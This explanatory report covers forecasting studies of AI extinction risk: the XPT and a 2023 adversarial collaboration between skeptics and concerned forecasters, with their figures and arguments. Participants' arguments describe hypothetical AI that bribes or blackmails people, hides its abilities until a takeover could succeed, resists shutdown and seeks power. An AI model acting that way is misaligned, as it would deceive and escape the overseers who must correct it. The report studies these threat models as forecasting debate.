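- A control group knew that the organizers would award the bonuses by lottery.

Paying people to predict a good panel's forecasts made them about as accurate as paying them to predict the outcomes, at least over a few weeks. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for matching the outcomes, −0.52 for people rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. Rewarding people for matching outcomes worked slightly better on a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts. The experiment didn't test whether the people who predict a panel best are also the most accurate forecasters.

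On ordinary questions, people who are good at predicting a superforecaster panel's forecasts are probably also good at predicting events, because the panel is usually close to the truth about things like next month's oil price. Nobody knows whether the panel is close to the truth about extinction by 2100, and the experts and superforecasters disagree about this. Using reciprocal scores to settle their disagreement therefore comes close to assuming that the panel is right.

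The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who did better on the short-run questions did not tend to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This is another reason to doubt that general forecasting skill leads people to low estimates.

Hadshar suggests that the scores may partly measure social knowledge. Superforecasters scored higher than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Their familiarity with one another may well explain why they scored higher than the experts, but it doesn't as easily explain why the experts who predicted better gave lower estimates.

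Closeness to the majority might explain that. Experts who already agreed with the superforecasters could predict the superforecasters' median just by assuming that others thought as they did. It would be more telling if people who were good at predicting others' forecasts on unrelated subjects, such as the cost of hydrogen, also gave lower forecasts of extinction. And if many experts thought the risk was high but accurately predicted the superforecasters' low forecasts, it would be hard to argue that worried experts simply didn't understand what everyone else thought.

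In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues treat these scores as a "silver standard", to be trusted only when they reduce noise or bias in forecasts or help predict real events. They expected forecasts made under reciprocal scoring to lose accuracy more slowly over time than ordinary forecasts, but they had no long-range data. FRI plans to use the XPT questions that come due in 2030 and 2050 to measure how well short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. It is also testing whether intersubjective accuracy is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts.

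## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: what eight weeks of debate changed

XPT participants had complained about slow comment threads, too many questions and opponents who knew little about machine learning. If those problems were why forecasts hardly changed, a better-run debate should change them more. FRI designed its 22-person follow-up study partly to test this. The study, which ran in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

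The debate changed little. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several participants said that events outside the study had changed their minds.

### Who took part and what they did

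FRI chose the 11 skeptics from people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. It looked for participants who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

To find 11 concerned participants, FRI began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected them all to give more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Several had good public records as short-range forecasters, so the two sides did not divide simply by forecasting experience.

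The group names fit some participants loosely. Two skeptics began the study with risk estimates of 3% and 1.5%, and three concerned participants began at 10% or less. Some skeptics also considered themselves worried about AI, and one said a 1% risk was high.

The skeptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on AI and the future, and other material suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation he co-founded. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned group had no comparable program on the skeptics' case.

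Both groups argued on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. Over the eight weeks, a participant could speak to only about four of the eleven people in the other group.

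FRI asked for 3 to 10 hours of work a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, which was the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics had more to read, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

### Forecasts before and after

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the start | Range at the end |
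|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The groups' forecasts never overlapped. At the end, the most worried skeptic forecast 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group forecast 2.4%.

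It isn't clear that the skeptics became more worried. Five of the eleven raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one made no change. The other corrected a typing error, which explains the very low minimum among the group's initial forecasts. The group's average forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though its median rose. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

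The concerned group had eleven members, so its median was the sixth-highest forecast. The same participant was sixth at the start and at the end, and went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk of AI more seriously than expected. The group's median therefore fell from 25% to 20% because of one person's revision, although five others also lowered their forecasts.

### Why people changed their forecasts

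OpenAI's GPT-4 had just come out when the study began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts mentioned such reactions or the prospect of regulation. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public attitudes and a statement on AI risk by leading figures in the field. The six participants' reductions total 55 percentage points. These three account for 38 of those points, including the 30-point drop.

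The debate did affect one of the other three, who went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to the possibility that AI would take control without causing extinction. This change hardly made their view of AI more optimistic. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought. The last went from 4% to 2.4% and gave no reason.

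Concerned participants had often said they would barely change their forecasts if governments adopted particular AI policies. Yet some lowered their forecasts substantially when policymakers merely began to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues point out this inconsistency, which is a reason to be cautious about what people say would change their minds.

Arguments influenced some skeptics. One raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a dangerous period in which AIs were gaining control over humans but were not yet clearly superior. Another became more worried after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down. But this skeptic later dropped below their starting forecast, partly because they expected regulation to hold back open-source AI research. The prospect of regulation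 therefore lowered forecasts on both sides, which did little to narrow the gap between them.

Some changes came from rereading the question. One skeptic raised their forecast after realizing that a collapse this century would count even if extinction followed much later. They then worked out that an economy small enough to meet the definition would mean at least 85% of people had died, and reversed part of the increase. Another skeptic doubled their forecast after seeing that most other people's forecasts were higher.

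During a call, one skeptic who had started at one in 100 million found a contradiction in their own views. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. But a forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so anyone who expects to raise theirs should raise it now. The skeptic multiplied their forecast by ten and eventually settled on one in a million, a number they admitted choosing with "very little in the way of logic".

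FRI had no comparison group of people who followed the news that spring without joining the debate, so it could only ask participants why they had changed their minds. People can be wrong about that. The concerned group might have become less worried without any debate, or the debate might have made them more willing to see the news as reassuring.

Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars said such a project had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it had not and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. Some could at least run studies together to see whose prediction held up, whereas FRI's participants were arguing about an event decades away, and talking to each other gave them little new evidence about it.

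### Did the two sides understand each other?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many XPT participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI. A couple of months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to answer, might not have been enough to absorb them. Other readers suspected instead that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their views.

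In a survey at the end of the 2023 study, FRI asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. It could then compare the arguments each group gave for its own view with those the other group gave for that same view.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' lists of arguments mostly matched. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for lower risk and the speed of AI progress as an argument for higher risk. One skeptic, whom the study calls Blake, wrote the concerned group's case from that group's point of view, complaining about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

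Each side's summaries of the other's arguments had gaps, though. FRI sorted the skeptics' own arguments under six headings, but only four of them appear in its list of the concerned group's summaries. The missing two are that there is too little evidence that AIs would want to harm people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues identify similar issues as major sources of the disagreement, namely how often AIs will develop dangerous goals and how long they will take to far surpass humans. The skeptics left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. These omissions don't prove a lack of understanding, because each person could name only three arguments. Some concerned participants did mention the argument that it takes a long time to bring AI into the economy.

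A more basic objection is that people can summarize an argument without grasping it, just as a student can write out a proof correctly without seeing why it works. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper level of understanding that perhaps takes longer to reach. Some participants complained that their opponents misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied.

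FRI didn't directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them. It could have set a harder test by mixing each group's arguments with versions written by its opponents and asking the group to pick out its own. Even passing that test would show only that people could imitate the other side. Either group can always say that the other has failed to understand at some deeper level, and nobody can test that claim if the only acceptable proof of understanding is agreement.

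The survey makes it hard to believe that these skeptics gave low forecasts because nobody had explained the case for concern. They had read it, questioned specialists about it and argued over it for weeks, and could state most of it. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement and understanding "moderate" in their summary but "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, since they tested only whether people could summarize the arguments.

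### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about later dates and about bad outcomes other than existential catastrophe. The list covered extinction caused by AI or by people using it, the population falling below half its 2023 level, and typical well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. FRI measured well-being by the score of the middle-ranked country in the *World Happiness Report*, which for 2020 to 2022 was Bolivia, at 5.7.

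| When at least one of these outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a total risk of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The skeptics' medians for the three periods sum to almost 40% because medians don't have to add up. The concerned group expected nearly all of the risk before 2100. The skeptics spread it out more, but placed about half of it before 2200. Their forecast for the eight centuries after that works out to only about 2.4% per century.

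80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from an organization that gives career advice, puts the emphasis on this result: even some skeptics think there is a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. But the totals include outcomes that wouldn't kill large numbers of people. The forecasts for 2100 show that the two groups were worried about different things:

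| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| The population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |
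| Well-being is between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Well-being is above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

The concerned group thought extinction far more likely than the skeptics did, but it also assigned almost three times as high a probability to a very happy world. Its members expected AI to change the world enormously, for better or worse. The skeptics gave more weight to a future not very different from the present, or one in which people develop powerful AI but make little use of it. They also assigned about twice as high a probability as the concerned group to AI leaving most people alive but miserable, for example under worldwide surveillance.

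The two groups may therefore have had different fears, despite their similar totals over 1,000 years. FRI didn't ask which bad outcomes people expected after 2100, so there is no way to tell whether the skeptics thought extinction would become much more likely or were mostly worried about lower well-being.

### Powerful AI, but whose world?

The skeptics' median forecast for powerful AI by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Doubt that AI will become this capable therefore can't explain the skeptics' low forecasts of extinction risk.

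The groups differed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". FRI looked into what the skeptics expected to happen in between. They thought some important tasks would still need humans, robots would improve slowly and people might choose not to deploy powerful systems.

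Some of the 405-year difference may come from the question's wording. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summary asked whether humans would count as displaced if they followed the advice of AIs that served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into AIs. Some skeptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, in a way that didn't fit FRI's questions. They could have given a very late date without thinking that AI would stay weak.

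### Would a few survivors make the difference?

Skeptics often argued that it would be very hard to kill everyone, but this was probably not the main disagreement. If it had been, the two groups should have given similar forecasts for a disaster that left many survivors. FRI asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

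The skeptics' figure was ten times their original forecast for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing everyone clearly mattered to them. The concerned group's forecast was 32 times the skeptics', down from 250 times, but the gap between them grew from 24.9 to 31 percentage points. The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause mass death at all, as well as whether anyone would survive.

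The skeptics' 1% may also include disasters that most people wouldn't blame on AI, because an event counted if it would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. Blake, who gave 1.5%, expected AI to become so much a part of life that it would probably be involved in almost any disaster on this scale other than an asteroid impact. One of Blake's examples was a war that turned nuclear because AI had changed the balance of power.

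### What the choice of participants means for the results

FRI picked participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common either view is. The concerned group's starting median of 25% for existential catastrophe was about eight times the AI experts' 3% for extinction in the XPT. A study of two moderate groups might have ended with much closer forecasts, but it would have been less useful for explaining why people disagree so strongly.

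Most of the skeptics were superforecasters and only two were domain experts, whereas FRI classed everyone in the concerned group as a domain expert. The study therefore can't show whether superforecasters' methods lead to low forecasts or whether FRI chose superforecasters who already made low forecasts. A group of superforecasters who were worried about AI would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

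Open Philanthropy funded the study. Its staff recommended or approved the concerned participants and suggested the skeptics' reading, and one of the specialists at the question sessions came from the foundation. A panel of its researchers, half from its work on global health and half from its work on long-term risks, would have decided whether AI had caused a catastrophe.

Any bias toward the concerned side should have made the skeptics easier to persuade, but their forecasts barely rose. A more serious problem is that many of the concerned participants came from the foundation's circle and the wider effective altruism community. Equally worried AI researchers from elsewhere might have made different arguments or been more open to the skeptics' arguments.

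FRI had also chosen people it thought would work well together, so stubborn personalities are unlikely to explain the lack of agreement. FRI suggests that future studies could use fewer participants who get along especially well, give them research assistants and more time, and have them meet in person.

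## The arguments each side gave

By the end of the adversarial collaboration, each group could recite most of the other's case. Breaking that case into separate claims makes it easier to see where the groups part. AI causes human extinction by 2100 only if all of these hold:

1. Someone builds very capable AI early enough in the century.
2. The AI acquires goals that conflict with human survival.
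3. People fail to notice this, or fail to correct it.
4. The AI is able to kill nearly everyone.
5. It does so before 2100.

Participants in the two FRI studies were not asked for a probability at each link, so most of the evidence is what they wrote and said. Hadshar quotes the XPT teams' summaries of their own discussions, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote at length from the collaboration's forum threads and one of its calls. In the collaboration, skeptics have aliases from A to K and concerned participants have aliases from P to Z. The participants in both studies were writing in 2022 or the spring of 2023, before or soon after GPT-4's release.

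### Capable AI, early enough

The two groups in the collaboration hardly differed on whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, which both thought very likely. XPT teams had more doubts. Those with low forecasts cited experts who thought deep learning would need another breakthrough, and they noted that AI enthusiasts had often predicted too much too soon. One team expected criminals, protesters and hostile states to slow AI down by attacking it, such as by poisoning its training data. Teams with high forecasts answered that recent progress had been faster than experts predicted, and that GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to.

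The skeptics accepted that powerful AI was coming but doubted that it would be powerful enough to cause extinction. The few tasks it couldn't do might be the important ones, just as a small number of difficult situations had delayed self-driving cars for years. They also expected physical skill to lag behind reasoning (roboticists call this Moravec's paradox), which would leave a brilliant AI with little control over mines, factories or armies. Quentin, in the concerned group, didn't think AI would need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do its damage through computer systems. Quentin was more impressed by the skeptics' argument that companies need years to work even a very good technology into the economy.

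The concerned group expected a short wait mainly because they thought AI that could do AI research would speed up its own improvement. Kim replied that many technologies help advance themselves without causing explosive progress. Books made it easier to write and print more books, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim also argued that a shortage of talent was very unlikely to be holding back the leading AI companies, since they employed only a few hundred of the world's millions of very clever people.

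Xander objected to this comparison because AI, unlike books and chips, would add researchers. He argued that a human researcher takes about 20 years to grow up, while a company could build a data center full of digital researchers much faster and run them at a small fraction of the cost. Dean answered that data centers also take years to build, and that chipmakers probably couldn't increase their output of AI processors even fivefold.

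The two groups did not resolve this important disagreement. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The skeptics' median was 2%, and every skeptic's forecast was below the lowest in the concerned group. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger concedes that the groups may have agreed about "powerful AI" but disagreed about how big a leap in ability it would be.

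### Goals that conflict with human survival

The skeptics argued that an AI could have countless goals, few of which require getting rid of people. It might pursue pure mathematics, for example, and if it needed resources, it could find far more of them in space. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would find that high. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but have never tried to wipe out worldwide.

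The concerned group replied that an AI could cause human extinction without wanting people dead, just as humans have wiped out many species without meaning to. One XPT team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, and another imagined servers that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. An AI might also see people as a threat, since they could switch it off or build a rival. On this view, even an indifferent AI is dangerous, so safety requires one that actively cares about human survival.

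Eve gave the most technical reply on the skeptics' side, drawing on Andrei Plakhov, an AI lead at the Russian company Yandex. Plakhov disputed the familiar story of an AI that turns the world into paper clips because its owner asked for as many as possible. He argued that engineers build limits into such goals, a practice called regularization, so the real goal would be closer to "make a lot of paper clips soon, without spending more than this". The reward levels off, and a quadrillion paper clips in a year could score worse than a billion in six months. Such a machine might steal, evade taxes or injure workers, but it would gain nothing by taking over the world.

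Wesley objected that researchers who worried about AI mostly didn't believe the paper-clip story, and cited a mathematical result on power-seeking that covers AIs with limited goals, including ones that settle for a good-enough outcome. Wesley thought that if an AI is powerful enough, the ordinary reasoning that leads it to steal could also leave humans with very little control. Eve countered that the behavior in these papers looked more like shortcuts that make a system worse at its job, and that nobody had shown how it leads to extinction. Stella worried that even if most developers set limits, someone would eventually build an AI without them, and the limited systems might be too limited to stop it.

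The two sides also disagreed about what AI learns from people. One skeptic expected AI to absorb human values because it trains on human writing and pursues goals that humans set. Stella replied that a system can copy human behavior without copying the thinking behind it, so it may act quite differently in a situation unlike its training.

The groups probably differed most over what AI would want and whether anyone could stop it. Their forecasts for extinction by 2100 offer a rough check. For extinction caused by people deliberately using AI to kill everyone, the concerned group's median was about 18 times the skeptics'. For extinction that the AI itself intended, it was about 800 times the skeptics', before rounding. Both cases require technology that can kill everyone, so most of the extra disagreement in the second case must come from those two questions. The exact ratios mean little because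 the skeptics' medians were only a few hundredths of a percent or less.

### Noticing and correcting the problem

James thought society would respond to dangerous AI like an immune system, with people as the killer cells, friendly AIs searching for hostile ones, and each harmful incident provoking a stronger defense. Dean expected people to catch a deceptive AI well before it became superintelligent, because early systems would lie badly and lying would take effort away from their work. In the XPT, teams with low forecasts noted that AI safety was a growing field. Some thought nobody would give an AI control of nuclear weapons, because its speed would add nothing useful and a misread sensor could start a war.

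Other XPT forecasters drew the opposite conclusion from the same example. Armies want to decide faster how to respond to a suspected nuclear attack, which gives them a reason to rely on AI. Riley, in the concerned group, explained that a company may also accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of getting rich, because it keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger. Riley also thought that the record on nuclear weapons and climate change was poor and that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems.

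The skeptics could accept most of that and still expect the early problems to be small enough to learn from. That expectation depends on dangerous AI revealing itself early. Ume doubted that it would, because an AI competent enough to take over would be foolish to show its abilities before it was likely to succeed.

James also described what he called the warning paradox. His forecast was low partly because safety researchers were worried enough to work on the problem, and their forecasts may have been high partly because people like him were not worried. He admitted that it might be unwise to have more confidence in the researchers' progress than they did.

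Few people in either group thought the safeguards of 2023 were good enough. Blake told Wesley that they looked inadequate and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't reconcile this with a forecast of around one in a thousand.

### Killing many people and killing everyone

People are hard to exterminate because they live everywhere. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a town in the Canadian Arctic reachable only by air or sea, which has nearly 10,000 people, about twice the XPT's threshold for extinction. Ike pointed to the more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea who live off the land. A virus that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million survivors. An XPT team added that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to see remote villagers as a threat.

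The concerned group thought this reasoning relied too much on weapons people can already imagine. In their view, a superintelligent AI could invent others, or spend years reshaping the world so that fewer people lived out of its reach. Riley expected that an AI willing to kill most people would have little reason to spare the rest, who might resist and would still use resources.

Kim argued that the AIs most able to exterminate humanity would have the least reason to try, because the more powerful an AI is, the less it has to fear from people. Weaker AIs would have more reason to try but would probably fail. Pascal replied that any AI capable of killing 60% of people would be clever enough to wait until it could be sure of killing everyone.

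Pascal then asked whether the skeptics would change their minds if extermination took less than 0.1% of an AI's resources. Flint said it would sway him, and Claire thought people might wipe out ants if it took that small a share of their own resources. The disagreement then became about how much power AI will control. Pascal doubted the share would fall so low if AI made the economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, to about 66 times its starting size, without radically new technology. He thought it fairly likely at 30% a year, which would multiply the economy by more than 2,600.

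The XPT medians show how much of the gap this link can account for. The middle row divides each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast:

| AI risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction, if there is a catastrophe | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

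The first two ratios multiply to give the third (5.6 × 1.4 ≈ 7.9), and most of the gap in extinction forecasts comes from the catastrophe row. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 25% in the middle row, their extinction forecast would have risen only to 0.53%. On a logarithmic scale, where ratios add instead of multiplying, the middle row accounts for about a sixth of the gap.

If superforecasters adopted the experts' 25% chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, the percentage-point gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts would shrink by 6%. If experts adopted the superforecasters' 18%, it would shrink by about a third, because experts apply that figure to a much larger risk of catastrophe. The forecasts of catastrophe and of extinction following it aren't fully separate, because some of the same reasoning lowered both. One XPT team thought logistics would be a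 serious obstacle even to killing 10% of people.

The difficulty of killing everyone mattered more in the collaboration. The skeptics thought existential catastrophe was about a tenth as likely as AI killing more than 60% of humanity, while the concerned group thought it was 60% to 80% as likely. By the same logarithmic measure, this difference accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the groups. The skeptics disagreed among themselves about this, though. Hank thought 60% of humanity dying was four or five times as likely as extinction, while Dean's forecasts for the two were 2.1% and 1.5%.

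### Before 2100

Blake thought the deadline alone justified a low forecast. The time left before 2100 is tiny on a geological timescale, and Blake suspected that people had picked the date because it is about one lifetime away. A machine that doesn't age would have no reason to hurry and could sterilize humanity slowly, so an extinction that began this century might finish in the next.

An FRI moderator, trying out the other side's case, suggested two reasons an AI might act quickly. As the universe expands, resources move permanently out of reach, and people who have built one powerful AI could soon build a competitor. Flint replied that an AI in a rush for resources should leave Earth quickly, since nearly all of them are elsewhere. Wesley did not insist that extinction would come this century. He compared humanity to the driver of a car with a stuck accelerator, whose good steering so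 far is little evidence of what will happen as the car keeps getting faster. Blake agreed that the car might crash, but not that anyone could predict it would crash on a particular stretch of road.

The survey after the XPT suggests that timing matters a good deal. Hadshar reports that, assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200. The extra century therefore cut the ratio between the groups' medians from six to a little over two, though part of the superforecasters' increase may come from dangers other than AI.

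### The dispute over multiplication

Three skeptics named the number of steps as their biggest disagreement with the concerned group. Their argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose someone gives each of the five links a 30% chance. The chance that all five hold is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24%

Someone who gives each link an 80% probability gets 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The two people's probabilities differ by less than a factor of three at each link, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 135. The collaboration's final medians, 0.12% and 20%, differed by a similar factor. Two groups can therefore make very different forecasts without either holding an extreme view about any single link.

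The concerned group thought the skeptics were multiplying the wrong probabilities. For example, humanity might survive only if researchers learn to control AI, every developer uses their methods, governments enforce the rules, nobody steals an unsafe system, and the safeguards keep working as AI improves. If each of these has an 80% chance, multiplying them gives a 33% chance of survival and therefore a 67% chance of extinction. Teshi called the skeptics' reasoning "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure".

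Both calculations are arithmetically sound, but they make opposite assumptions about what one failure does. The skeptics assume that extinction requires every step in their chain, so preventing any one step prevents extinction, while the concerned group assumes that any one failure on its list is enough to cause it. A single step in one calculation can also hide a calculation of the other kind. For example, "people fail to correct the AI" looks like one unlikely event, but if 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their AI under control, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 36%. An XPT team made this point without the calculation, warning that it takes just one careless actor.

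Blake answered that the world is too complicated for either list, and that unforeseen events will probably interrupt the path to extinction. Wesley asked why almost all the unforeseen possibilities should turn out well for humans.

Multiplying also goes wrong when people treat the links as independent. The calculation works only if each 30% is the chance of that link given that all the earlier ones have held, and this can be very different from the chance someone would give it in isolation. Imagine there is a one-in-four chance that AI is by nature very hard to control, in which case each link has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every link still comes out at 30%:

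0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

But the chance that all five hold is now

0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 15%

That is about 60 times the 0.24% from simple multiplication. If the first link holds, AI is probably the hard-to-control kind, so the chance of the second link rises from 30% to 70%.

One link can also make another less likely. If James is right about the immune system, an openly hostile AI makes a strong response more likely. Suppose each of five links has an 80% chance, for a total of 33%. If the chance of people failing to correct the AI drops to 20% once its goals become dangerous, the total falls to 8%. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that the events they asked about were not independent, but they didn't measure how strongly one depended on another.

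Even careful multiplication gives a result that depends on how many steps the forecaster divides the scenario into. A participant who commented on Hadshar's summary suspected that people who can't picture a step clearly give it a probability close to 50%. Five steps at 50% give about 3%, and ten give about 0.1%, so anyone who does this can lower their forecast by listing more steps.

One of the best-known lists of steps to an AI catastrophe is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically by 2070, 80% that there would be strong incentives to build it, 40% that it would be much harder to make safe than to make superficially attractive, and 65% that some of these systems would seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Each figure assumes the steps before it, and together they give about 14%.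 Further steps brought his estimate for existential catastrophe down to 5%.

A skeptic in the collaboration multiplied their answers to Carlsmith's questions and got about one-hundredth of their forecast at the time, 0.2%. They lowered their forecast only to 0.1%, about 50 times the result of the multiplication, explaining that the date was too far off for anyone to know what would happen and that they disliked forecasting 0%.

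## The search for events by 2030 that would change minds

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration couldn't agree on how to multiply probabilities for an event decades away, but FRI hoped they could at least agree on what to watch for in the meantime. If they disagreed about AI risk because they had different expectations for the next few years, events by 2030 would show whose expectations were right and should bring their forecasts closer together. FRI asked participants to propose cruxes, measured how much each one would change their forecasts, and found that most would change them very little.

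### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, FRI picked about 11 promising ones and quickly turned them into forecasting questions. This produced 33 "flash" questions, which participants were supposed to answer in about ten minutes each. FRI then chose four questions for about an hour's work each:

- Will world output grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070?
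- Will AI cause two disasters within three years of each other, the second much worse than the first?
- Will the US government adopt at least five of twelve AI policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy?
- Will an independent evaluator find that AI could sustain itself and avoid being shut down?

All the questions except the one about growth had a 2030 deadline. Some of the four repeated flash questions with slightly different wording.

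For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. FRI then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, since the two cases have to average out to the person's overall forecast.

Conditional forecasts can easily be mistaken for claims about cause and effect. Someone might expect more risk in a world with strict AI laws because only something alarming would get such laws passed, even if they think the laws would help. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants answered this way. Their answers therefore show what they would infer from an event, but not whether they think it would make AI safer.

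### Measuring the value of information

FRI needed a way to compare likely events that would change a forecast slightly with unlikely ones that would change it a lot. Its main measure is the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects their log score on the main question to improve once they know how the crux turned out. This is the same as the expected fall in their uncertainty, measured by entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy is

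H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%. If c is the chance that the crux happens, then

VOI = H(risk now) − [c × H(risk if it happens) + (1 − c) × H(risk if it doesn't)]

FRI's published figures match this formula with base-10 logarithms. In one of its examples, Alice puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% and thinks a certain crux is 35% likely. Her forecast would rise to 28% if the crux happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The three entropies are H(20%) = 0.2173, H(28%) = 0.2575 and H(15.7%) = 0.1887, so

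VOI = 0.2173 − (0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887) = 0.0045

If the crux happened, Alice would be less certain, because 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is. The crux still has a positive value because it is more likely not to happen, which would leave her more certain.

The most informative question Alice could ask is whether AI will cause the catastrophe. The answer would remove all her uncertainty, so its VOI is 0.2173. Her crux scores about 2% of that, roughly the same as the concerned group's best cruxes for 2030.

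### Why skeptics couldn't expect to change much

Suppose a skeptic forecasts a 0.1% risk and thinks there is a probability q that events by 2030 will raise this to 1% or more. Today's 0.1% should equal the average of the forecasts the skeptic expects to hold later. None of those can be negative, so the cases in which the skeptic reaches 1% contribute at least q × 1% to the average. Therefore

q × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so q ≤ 10%

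A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give a 20% chance of moving to 1%, because their average future forecast would then be at least 0.2%, and their current forecast should equal that average. They can give a 10% chance only if they would drop to zero in every other case. If they would drop only to 0.05%, they can give at most about 5%. Their chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20% can't be more than 0.5%.

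The concerned group could consistently assign a much higher probability to changing their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 20% can think it 80% likely that their estimate will fall to 1%, as long as they expect it to rise to 96% otherwise.

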